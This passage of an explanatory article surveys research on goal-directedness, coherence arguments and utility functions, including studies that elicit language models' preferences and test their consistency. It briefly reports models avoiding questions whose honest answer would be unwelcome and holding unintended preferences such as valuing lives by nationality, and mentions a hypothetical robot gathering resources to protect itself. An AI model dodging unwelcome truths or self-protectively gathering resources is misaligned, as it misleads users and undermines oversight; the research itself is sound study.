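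Bush and colleagues also tested whether the plans guide behaviour. In 200 specially designed levels, the network normally walked the shorter of two routes. When they added patterns learned by their classifiers to the network's last layer, it took the longer route 98.8 percent of the time. In another 200 levels, the same method made it push a box the long way round 80.6 percent of the time. Random patterns of similar size produced these results 27.8 and 4.1 percent of the time, respectively.

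*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) describes much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. Particular channels store the planned moves in each direction, and the connections between them extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the route and erase its last few steps so that another route can form. When two routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. The agent that wanders in the corridor has no similar mechanism for suppressing one option while it pursues the other.

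The network can also store plans for different times. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one set of channels holds the second move until the first is complete. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 route-holding channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. In earlier work, Taufeeque's group had found that the network often pauses before it acts and that its plan changes faster during these pauses, though someone who saw only the moves might take them for indecision. All these plans serve the single goal of solving the puzzle, so they show how a network can settle conflicts between routes, not how it would weigh two unrelated goals.

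Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to that question with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. They described a grid to it in text and told it to reach a goal square. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards it.

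Arghal and colleagues suggest that the instruction conflicted with something the model had learned in training, such as that keys usually mean progress in a game. If so, the key, like the corner of the maze, used to go along with success and still attracts the agent when it no longer helps. The key rarely kept the model from the goal, which it reached in 98.9 percent of these attempts. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, which the model picked up 67.3 percent of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4 against 75.5 percent), but with about 100 attempts of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

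Some of the model's wrong moves came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a rival goal. Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map from its internal activity, which usually placed the agent and the goal within a square or two of their true positions. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. They could also decode some of the model's plans. They could predict its next move 41.5 percent of the time before it reasoned in text and 66.5 percent of the time afterward. Their best predictions got all of the next five moves right only 7.3 percent of the time, but guessing would be right only about 0.1 percent of the time.

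Unlike the Sokoban researchers, Arghal and colleagues could not steer the agent using what they had decoded. Editing a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect on the agent's moves. They could change its behaviour only by editing all the layers together, either at the positions that held the grid or just before the agent gave its move. They have therefore not established that the decoded map and plans cause the agent's behaviour.

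## When a utility function predicts behaviour

An observer could name food, cheese or a marked square as the goal of the agents in the corridor, the maze and the grid before watching them. If the observer can choose the goal afterwards, any behaviour maximises some utility function. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah used this fact against coherence arguments, the arguments that an agent that avoids needless losses has a utility function. His best-known example is a robot that only twitches.

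### A function for every twitch

Suppose the robot jerks left or right ten times. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. If we give a utility of 1 to the sequence the robot follows and 0 to the other 1,023, the robot maximises utility perfectly. Shah's general version works for any agent. It gives a point whenever the agent does what its policy prescribes, given everything that has happened so far, and nothing otherwise.

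One reader pointed out that the general version must be corrected so that the agent gets nothing after its first wrong action. Otherwise, a robot that is about to wear out could gain by skipping one twitch to oil itself and then twitching for years. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might even gather resources to protect itself. Shah's robot would not, since it could be just a motor that follows a random number generator, but the two robots would behave alike until something threatened to stop them.

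The same device can justify a money pump. In an example from Grace, a traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up back home with less money but wanted the days in Paris, so the airline hasn't exploited them. The professor might likewise have thought that passing through three contracts was worth $60.

Letting utility depend only on the state of the world at a single moment would block this excuse, but it would also exclude some reasonable goals. Richard Ngo gives the example of an author who hopes that at least one person will read her book in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world at any single moment may not show whether she succeeded. Letting utility depend on whole histories would allow for her goal, but it would just as easily allow a utility function that the robot maximises by twitching.

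Utility functions are useful because they are short. Describing someone's choices among ten options pair by pair takes 45 comparisons, while a ranking takes ten entries and covers pairs we have never seen the person choose between. The robot's function lacks this advantage because it only lists the robot's twitches. We can't write it down until we know what the robot will do, so we can't use it to predict the robot's behaviour.

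Shah argued against the claim that mathematics alone shows that a very intelligent machine will pursue goals. In principle, a machine could have an excellent model of the world and still always choose the option labelled "A". He thought people would probably build machines that pursue goals, but for practical reasons.

### Which functions should count

Wentworth replied that coherence theorems assume more than Shah's construction does, namely that the agent can spend some resource, such as money or energy, and would rather not waste it. We then infer its other preferences from what it spends to get from one situation to another. If it could have reached the same situation using less of the resource, whatever the circumstances, it isn't maximising utility in this sense. A robot that twitches for an hour and ends up in the same place with less charge in its battery fails this test, and so does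 the agent that wanders in the corridor, if we count steps as a resource. Similarly, Afriat's test for shoppers can rule out some behaviour because it assumes that they prefer more to less.

This works only if the agent cares about the resource, or about something the resource can buy. Another participant in the debate imagined a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market who don't care how much pretend money they finish with, but love making prices match their favourite silly numbers. Their market would offer easy profits that nobody takes. A critic answered that these teenagers would soon run out of money and leave the trading to classmates who wanted to win. That may be true of a market, but it doesn't show that a single agent will start to care about money.

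Shah accepted that the theorems have content once we specify the resources, and that the resources are often obvious for a particular system. Wentworth gave the example of a bacterium that has to use its energy efficiently as it swims in search of food. Shah objected to applying the theorems to an unspecified intelligent machine. Wentworth agreed that the existence of suitable resources needs its own argument, and their views ended up close.

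One of Grace's two replies is that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviour more likely. AI Impacts likewise accepts that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, but still sees some pressure towards goals.

Her second reply is that coherence concerns the preferences an agent actually has, not those an observer can invent for it. She imagines a creature called Alex that twitches on the ground. Suppose Alex twitches because it has several conflicting urges, none of which is an urge to twitch. An observer can still write down a function that Alex maximises, but Alex is doing badly by its own standards. If it can notice this and change, it will probably stop twitching, which we would have no reason to expect from the observer's function. Grace expects such changes mostly to refine existing desires, so she also doubts that they would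 often produce a creature devoted to one exact series of twitches.

Ngo objected that nobody has said what these internal preferences are. Grace describes them as a tendency to favour some outcomes over others across many circumstances, which is another description of behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and people do die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that a person has a number of health points. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it would still be a great advance to prove that the best way to prioritise patients involves such points. Ngo agreed that the points might help a doctor decide whom to treat first, but thought they would mislead anyone building an artificial liver, and that utility functions could mislead people designing an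 AI in the same way.

Grace and Shah found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Both accepted that an agent with weak or conflicting goals may face pressure to pursue them more consistently, although neither knew how strong that pressure is. Shah doubted the earlier step from being intelligent to having any goals at all.

Another approach is to ask when a utility function helps an observer. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* acknowledges that every object perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to whatever the object actually causes. But it argues that something's behaviour will seem goal-directed to you if it is a good idea for you to model that thing as a maximiser. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had long held a similar view, that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

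### Scoring the prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. This number measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can see where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. We represent the hypothesis that it wants the cheese with a utility of +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it.

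The next step is to predict what a mouse with this goal would do. A mouse may want the cheese but be too clumsy to always reach it, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that a mouse could achieve, from always missing the cheese to always getting it. For each one, they take the most random policy that achieves it, because any less random policy would add a guess about the mouse's habits that the goal doesn't justify. Entropy measures randomness, which explains the name.

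For a single decision, these policies choose each action with probability proportional to *e*^(*βu*), where *u* is the action's expected utility and *β* measures how strongly the goal affects the choice. At *β* = 0, the mouse moves at random. As *β* grows, the mouse goes to the cheese more reliably. If *β* is negative, it tends to avoid the cheese.

Finally, we find which of these policies best predicts the real mouse, and compare it with guessing:

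score = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( ln *q*(action | situation) − ln(1/*k*) ) ]

Here *q* stands for each of the most random policies in turn, and *k* is the number of actions available. The sum covers all the agent's decisions, and E is the average over the situations the agent meets and the actions it takes. Logarithms let us add the evidence from separate decisions.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting policy has *β* = ln 2, which makes the two weights 2 and ½ and the probability of approaching the cheese 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's action is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss would average ln ½ = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

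When there are several decisions, the calculation starts from the last one and works backwards, as in the table of values for the corridor. It uses a smoothed value that takes account of all the next squares, instead of the value of the best one alone. A computer then raises *β* if the real agent gets more utility than the model and lowers it if the agent gets less.

Multiplying every utility by two doesn't change the score, because halving *β* gives the same policies. If a simpler method fixed *β* at 1, doubling the utilities would improve the average log prediction for a mouse that always finds the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse's behaviour hadn't changed. The score is 0 for any goal that the agent can't affect.

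If we don't know the goal, we can try many utility functions and keep the highest score. For the mouse there are effectively only three: getting the cheese has a higher utility than missing it, a lower one, or the same.

### Ten moves to the left

Suppose an agent has *n* moves and must go left every time to reach some food. If it always goes left, the best-fitting policy predicts each move with certainty, while guessing gives each move a probability of one half. Each move adds ln 2, so the agent scores *n* × ln 2. If the agent tosses a coin at every step, no policy predicts its moves better than guessing, so it scores 0. This makes precise the claim that a utility function predicts behaviour better when the agent is committed.

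Between these extremes, the score depends on which utility function we test. The table shows agents with ten moves. One function gives utility only for reaching the food, and the other for every step to the left.

| Chance of going left at each move | Chance of reaching the food | Score if only arrival counts | Score if every left step counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 5.95 | 6.37 |
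| 90% | 34.9% | 1.77 | 3.68 |
| 75% | 5.6% | 0.17 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

An agent that goes left nine times in ten has a clear tendency, but a utility function that rewards only reaching the food predicts its moves poorly. The agent usually misses the food, and the most random policy that succeeds as often spreads its failures evenly over the other 1,023 paths, whereas the agent's failures are mostly paths with only one or two wrong steps. The second function predicts these failures better.

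Sticking to a choice raises the score even if the agent has never ranked its goals. Suppose there is also water ten steps to the right, and the agent picks a direction at random and then keeps to it. A function that assigns both ends equal value can't predict the first move but predicts the other nine with certainty, so the agent scores 9 × ln 2, or 6.24. The same applies to Petersen's hungry and thirsty mule.

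A lock affects the score differently from a resolution. If a lock stops the saver from taking the $10 due on Tuesday, she has only one option that day, so Tuesday's choice adds nothing to the score, because ln 1 = 0. The evidence about what she wants comes from Monday, when she could have refused the lock. If she had waited for the $15 without a lock, Tuesday's choice would also have counted.

Suppose the twitching robot moves one step with each twitch. It takes five steps to the left and five to the right in a fixed, irregular order, ending where it began. If utility can depend only on the robot's final position, the utility function that best predicts its behaviour rewards ending at the starting point. There are 252 orders that do this, and the most random policy that always ends there makes them equally likely. The robot's actual order then has a probability of 1 in 252, compared with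 1 in 1,024 by guessing. The score is ln(1,024 ÷ 252), or 1.40, about a fifth of the committed agent's score.

If utility can depend on the robot's position after every twitch, the score goes back up to 6.93, because the positions reveal the twitches. Shah's objection therefore still applies to a score with no limits on the candidate functions. MacDermott and colleagues say that any measure of this kind must avoid functions that merely copy the agent's behaviour. They do this by limiting the facts utility may depend on to ones that exclude the agent's own actions, but the robot example shows that this isn't always enough. They also mention the alternative of penalising complicated functions.

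### Tests beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On 30 percent of moves, wind pushes the agent one square further up than it intended. It gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else.

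In the first experiment, the agents made a fixed share of their moves at random and otherwise made the best move. The researchers scored them against the true rewards and against functions of the agent's position that a small neural network found. When 10 percent of moves were random, the scores were 2.4 for the true rewards and 26.1 for the network's functions. They fell to 0.20 and 2.9 at 50 percent, and to 0.003 and 0.10 at 70 percent.

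As expected, both scores fall as the agent becomes more random. The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is more surprising, since the agent making the best moves was pursuing the true rewards. One likely reason is that the model assumes serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas an agent that sometimes acts at random makes both equally often. The network could fit a function under which the serious mistakes mattered less.

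The second experiment used agents that always made the best move, but varied the size of the goal.

| Length of the goal in squares | Score for the true rewards | Score for the network's functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. This explains most of the fall in the middle column, although the score rises slightly at the end. The scores for the network's functions stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the goal, and a function that rewards only that part describes its route more exactly. An observer who picked the function with the best score would conclude that the agent wanted something narrower than the goal it was built to pursue.

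The first row also shows that a search over many functions can get stuck before it finds the best one. The search should do at least as well as the true rewards if it can represent them, but here it scored 34.3, against 37.8 for the true rewards. Because the search can get stuck, its result is only a lower bound. Both experiments used a tiny world, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be impractical in large ones. It also requires running different policies in the agent's environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough.

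### What a high score can hide

The score can be misleadingly high or low, depending on which facts the utility function can take into account. If utility can depend on the agent's own actions, every agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model by the text it produces would tell us little. If utility can't depend on the fact that the agent cares about, the score may be low even though the agent is pursuing a goal. They therefore don't treat a low score as evidence that the agent has no goal.

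In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera limit the candidates in another way. They compare how likely a policy is under two methods of generating policies. Both methods draw a random reward function and pick a nearly optimal policy for it, but the first assigns rewards to all states and the second to only a few. A policy counts as more goal-directed the more likely it is under the second method relative to the first. This favours agents whose behaviour can be explained by a few important states, so an irregular series of twitches should score low.

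A high score also doesn't show whether the agent seeks the goal or avoids it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it, because the cheese's position perfectly predicts what each will do. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, and other colleagues use a measure that does distinguish seeking a goal from avoiding it. It compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. Full use scores 1, random performance scores 0, and anything worse than random is negative. An agent that builds a poor tower of blocks because it measures them badly can still score 1 if it made full use of the abilities it has. Unlike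 the earlier measure, this one separates lack of skill from lack of effort, but the researchers first have to find out what the agent is able to do.

That newer measure may suit language models better for another reason. Arghal and colleagues doubt that maximum-entropy models correctly describe the mistakes language-model agents make. If an agent's errors come from misreading a grid, for example, they needn't become rarer as their consequences get worse.

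The score also describes only the situations in which we observed the agent. A function that valued the cheese and one that valued the corner would both have predicted the maze-solving network's behaviour well until the researchers moved the cheese. Two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the world. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing the environment to see which goals still predict the agent's behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

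Varying the situation exposes some systems that only appear to pursue a goal. A mouse that always goes left would score 0.69 if the cheese were always on the left, but it scores 0 when the cheese is there only half the time. However, a mouse that reflexively follows the smell of cheese gets the same perfect score as one that remembers the cheese, imagines both routes and chooses between them. To tell those two apart, we would have to look at what happens inside them, as researchers did with the maze and Sokoban networks.

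## Language models asked what they prefer

Researchers can also ask a language model directly which of two outcomes it prefers. In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that a utility function fits the answers, and that the fit is better for larger, more capable models. Their 510 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They also found some preferences the developers hadn't intended, such as valuing the lives of people of some nationalities above others. "Preference" here means revealed preference, which doesn't imply that a model feels anything.

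### Fitting the function

A language model may answer the same question differently on different attempts, so researchers ask about each pair of options several times, usually in both orders, and record how often each option wins. They then find the scores for the options that best reproduce these results. Mazeika's group used a statistical model from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which each comparison adds a random error to both scores and the higher total wins. The similar Bradley–Terry model converts the difference *d* between two scores into a probability of winning, 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*d*)). Equal scores give each option a 50 percent chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 percent.

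Researchers leave some comparisons out of the fitting and check whether the scores predict them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They used four groups of options: lives saved among followers of different religions, lives saved among different animal species, lives saved in different countries, and policy proposals. They fitted a separate function for each model and group. On average, the functions predicted 94.4 percent of the held-out choices correctly, and the worst predicted 88.9 percent. They are much better at prediction than the twitching robot's function, which could only be used to list what the robot had already done.

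### One ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether a single ranking could underlie such answers. They used seven fairly small models that anyone can download and four sets of 50 items. For two sets, the models answered factual questions about which of two American cities has more people and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. For the third, they chose the funnier of two jokes. For the fourth, which came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, they chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each set, in four wordings and both orders.

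Suppose one ranking lies behind the answers, and every option's score has the same kind of independent random error. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. A larger lead can't make an option win less often, so A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, A must beat C at least 73 percent of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts 88 percent.

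GPT-OSS 20B violated the condition badly. It usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Some violations will appear by chance in any finite set of answers, so Chawla and colleagues simulated how large they would be if a single ranking were correct, without assuming a particular formula for the errors. The real violations were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. They also remained when the researchers examined each wording and order separately, so differences between the prompts can't fully explain them.

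The test doesn't rule out that a model has a single ranking and makes errors that vary from option to option. If its answers about C are especially erratic, A could beat B almost every time but beat C less often, even though A is always ranked first. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't distinguish correlated errors from their preferred explanation, that each model draws on several rankings.

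Several consistent rankings can together produce a cycle. Suppose a model uses each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in the eighteenth century. John and David, the subagents who shared a pizza, could each veto a swap, but here a single ranking decides each answer.

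In the mixture model that Chawla and colleagues fitted, each answer begins with a random draw of one of up to five rankings, where ranking *k* has probability *w*ₖ. The chance that option *i* then beats option *j* is

*α*ₖ ÷ 2 + (1 − *α*ₖ) ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(*s*ᵢₖ − *s*ⱼₖ))),

where *s*ᵢₖ is the score of option *i* in ranking *k*, and *α*ₖ is the chance of ignoring the scores and tossing a coin. A computer estimates all these quantities from the answers. The researchers summarise the weights as an effective number of rankings, *e*^(−Σ *w*ₖ ln *w*ₖ), which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. They also fitted the model to human answers from the Moral Machine, which gave three rankings with weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent, or effectively 2.57 rankings.

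| | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

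*The fitting procedure did not converge well.

The human figure describes a group, because the answers came from many people. The most common human ranking protects children and pregnant women, and the second most common protects law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B has only one ranking, which resembles the first. Most of the other models need about as many rankings as the human group, or more. Chawla and colleagues suggest this is because models learn from text by millions of authors and feedback from many annotators, whose values conflict.

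But a model can need several rankings without having several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B needed 4.86 rankings for city populations, which are a matter of fact. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings, with a combined weight of 41 percent, placed Denver third among the 50 cities, while its main ranking placed it forty-first. These rankings reflect conflicting beliefs about Denver's population, and looking it up would resolve the conflict.

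The counts are also rough. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is close to the mixture model's limit of five, and in tests on simulated data the method was reliable only up to four rankings. Gemma 4 31B has one ranking for the Moral Machine but still violated strong stochastic transitivity more than chance would explain, so the mixture doesn't explain its contradictions. The best evidence for the mixture is that it usually predicted pairs of items left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. It gained little on jokes and city populations, even though several language models had counts above two there.

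### Answers that no mixture fits

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested the idea of several rankings more directly. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral value such as loyalty, fairness or sanctity, and asked which violation was worse. They compared seven values at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which made 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each answer from the model's probabilities for the first word or symbol of its reply, so they didn't need to ask repeatedly.

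In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking agreed with the model's more probable answer to every question. In just 8 sets, the model gave at least 90 percent probability to every answer that followed the ranking. A mixture of rankings could reproduce the probabilities in just 13 sets.

A model's more common answers can all follow one ranking even when no mixture of rankings would produce the percentages observed. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C 60 percent of the time. The more common answers all follow the ranking A-B-C. If each answer came from a randomly drawn ranking, A would be above B in 90 percent of the draws and B above C in 90 percent, so both would hold in at least 80 percent. A would also be above C in all of those draws, so the model would have to choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time, rather than 60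 percent.

This result counts against the explanation in terms of several rankings, because the mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted is a special case of the mixtures tested here. Its coin tosses and random errors are also equivalent to drawing from a larger set of rankings. However, the two studies used different models and dilemmas, and they treated the order of presentation differently. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, and in 26 of 30 comparisons, presenting the same pairs in the opposite order changed the ranking of the values or the failures of transitivity. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm the worst of the seven violations in one order and the second least bad in the other.

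When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the test for one ranking and the test for a mixture. Their averaged rankings were almost identical and, like most people's, had physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. But they matched none of the models' individual sets. The mixture model in the other study also pools all the wordings and orders, so it may make a model's answers look more orderly than they are in any one setting.

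### Accurate predictions from a ranking that fails

In Zhou and Ackerman's study, a single ranking predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices, but a study using the Moral Machine rejected a single ranking for nearly every model. The models may explain part of the difference, since the two studies had none in common and Zhou and Ackerman used several that were larger. The options also differed. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a separate function to each group of similar options, whereas the people in the Moral Machine differ in age, sex, occupation and whether they are crossing legally, and a model may weigh these factors differently from one pair to the next.

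The two studies' results differ mainly because they measured different things. Suppose a model chooses A over B 95 percent of the time, B over C 95 percent of the time, and A over C 75 percent of the time. The ranking A-B-C correctly predicts the more common choice for all three pairs, but the answers violate strong stochastic transitivity because 75 is less than 95. A prediction score depends mostly on which option the model chooses more often, while a test of strong stochastic transitivity also depends on how often the model chooses it. With enough answers, a statistical test can detect even a small violation. When Chawla and colleagues looked at each wording and order separately, the typical excess over chance was less than 10 percentage points for every model and task, and often only 1 to 4. A single ranking can therefore predict most choices well and still be systematically wrong.

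In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found both results in the same data. They argued that a real preference should survive an improvement to the preferred option. If a model prefers saving a forest to funding a museum, it should also prefer saving the forest and its river to funding the museum. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. If a model's preferences are consistent, improving an outcome should never make it win less often against the same statement.

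Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 percent of these seven-step series met this standard. But a statistical model given the desirability of each version and the statement it was paired with predicted held-out choices well. When it compared a trial where the outcome won with one where it lost, it assigned a higher probability of winning to the trial where the outcome won 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.4 percent when the researchers shuffled the seven steps.

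When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time, so the failures don't come from confusion about which version is better. The models therefore contradict themselves, in a cycle like the professor's, when they prefer the improved outcome to the original, the original to some other statement, and that other statement to the improved outcome.

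The standard is strict enough that a series fails if the outcome wins 10 of 20 trials at one step and 9 at the next. But a series passes if the win rate never changes, so a model that always chose the other statement would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 80.1 percent, but its win rates changed unusually little as the outcomes improved. It may seem consistent partly because the improvements had little effect on its choices.

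### The same options in another order

When the options differ in only two numbers, models look much more consistent. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investments described by their expected return *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, a measure of risk. The models answered without reasoning first, and several dated from 2024. The utility function *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²) fitted most models' choices well. A larger *β* means a stronger dislike of risk. Every model was risk-averse, but *β* was nearly four times as large for some as for others, so a client's portfolio could depend on whose model gave the advice.

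None of the models favoured an investment with a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative. Their preferences also contained few cycles. When a model preferred one investment to a second and the second to a third, it almost always preferred the first to the third. Eleven models did so at least 95.7 percent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 85.7 percent.

But when the two investments were identical, most models strongly favoured one position. GPT-4o, for example, chose its less favoured position less than 1 percent of the time on average, although an indifferent model should choose each half the time. This bias doesn't matter when the options are the same, but it can decide the choice when they are nearly equal in value. Before looking for cycles, Buchanan and Foster removed the bias by averaging each model's answers over the two orders. That may be one reason they found fewer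 contradictions than Wasson and colleagues, who kept the two orders separate.

They also added a third investment that was clearly worse than both of the others. If a model's utilities are stable, this should not change its odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. On their index, where 1 means no change in the odds, the models' averages ranged from 0.122 (equivalent to the odds changing by a factor of about 15) to 0.920 (a factor of about 1.2). The models usually still preferred the same investment, but the strength of their preference changed.

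Models are also inconsistent when asked about prices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what someone wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, and asked what that person would pay. The answers are judgments about someone else's preferences rather than the model's own, but companies are starting to build shopping and booking systems on such judgments.

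Suppose a model says that a traveller would pay up to $200 for one hotel room and up to $260 for another, and both cost $180. The second room is then the better deal by $60, so its price could rise by $60 before the traveller stopped preferring it. Ford and colleagues also asked directly, in a separate prompt, how much the price could rise. A utility function measured in dollars can fit the answers only if the two methods agree on average, and they often didn't.

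Five of the six models failed a test of overall consistency for all nine combinations of descriptions and products, and the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, failed for four. The best-fitting utility function differed from the models' average answers by 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9 to 44.9 percent for hotels. Qwen had the largest error for hotels, so it probably failed fewer tests because its answers varied more, which makes a systematic discrepancy harder to detect.

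In 2.1 to 12.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers. This resembles the behaviour of the gamblers who chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. The test assumes that each extra dollar matters equally, which may not hold for a traveller on a tight budget. The researchers also didn't ask people the same questions.

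### Choosing an outcome and working for it

If a model really wants an outcome, we might expect it to work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by asking their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In the prompt, each task was a competition, and a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other models judged which of the two pieces was better without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

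The judges preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could do better, since the judges preferred their work 76.8 percent of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. The judges also preferred the work 61.2 percent of the time when the prompt told the model it was "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled".

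The sentence about the sponsor can affect the quality of the models' work. When the promised outcome was harmful, their work won only 40.5 percent of the time against work done with no promised outcome. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, which may be why the models responded. The fitted utilities therefore predict what models choose in a questionnaire, but not how well they work for the outcomes they rank highly.

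*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then begin the one they chose. Some choices were between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Among tasks involving the same amount of text, models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing crossword clues.

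Other choices were between questions, some from Quora and some written by the researchers to prompt the kind of text models produce when they can write about anything. Nearly all the models liked the researchers' questions best. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Two models' rankings of the ten types of question typically had a correlation of about 0.79.

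These findings are compatible, since a worker might prefer one assignment to another but do both equally well. Zhou and Ackerman cite similar results from Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they did tasks. A utility function could therefore help a company predict which task a model will pick, but not how well the model will do it.

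### Size, reasoning and revision

Mazeika's group found that preferences become more consistent as models grow. Wang and colleagues found some support for this in choices that models had to act on. They estimated how often three randomly chosen options form a cycle and compared this with each model's score on a general index of ability. For the Quora questions, the correlation was −0.67, so more capable models tended to have fewer cycles.

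Part of this trend comes from weaker models that often choose an option because of its position. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For choices between professional tasks, leaving out the biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep every model in the comparison because a cycle is inconsistent whatever caused it. But the cause matters when trying to fix the inconsistency, since presenting the options in both orders can cancel out a position bias but not a real conflict between rankings.

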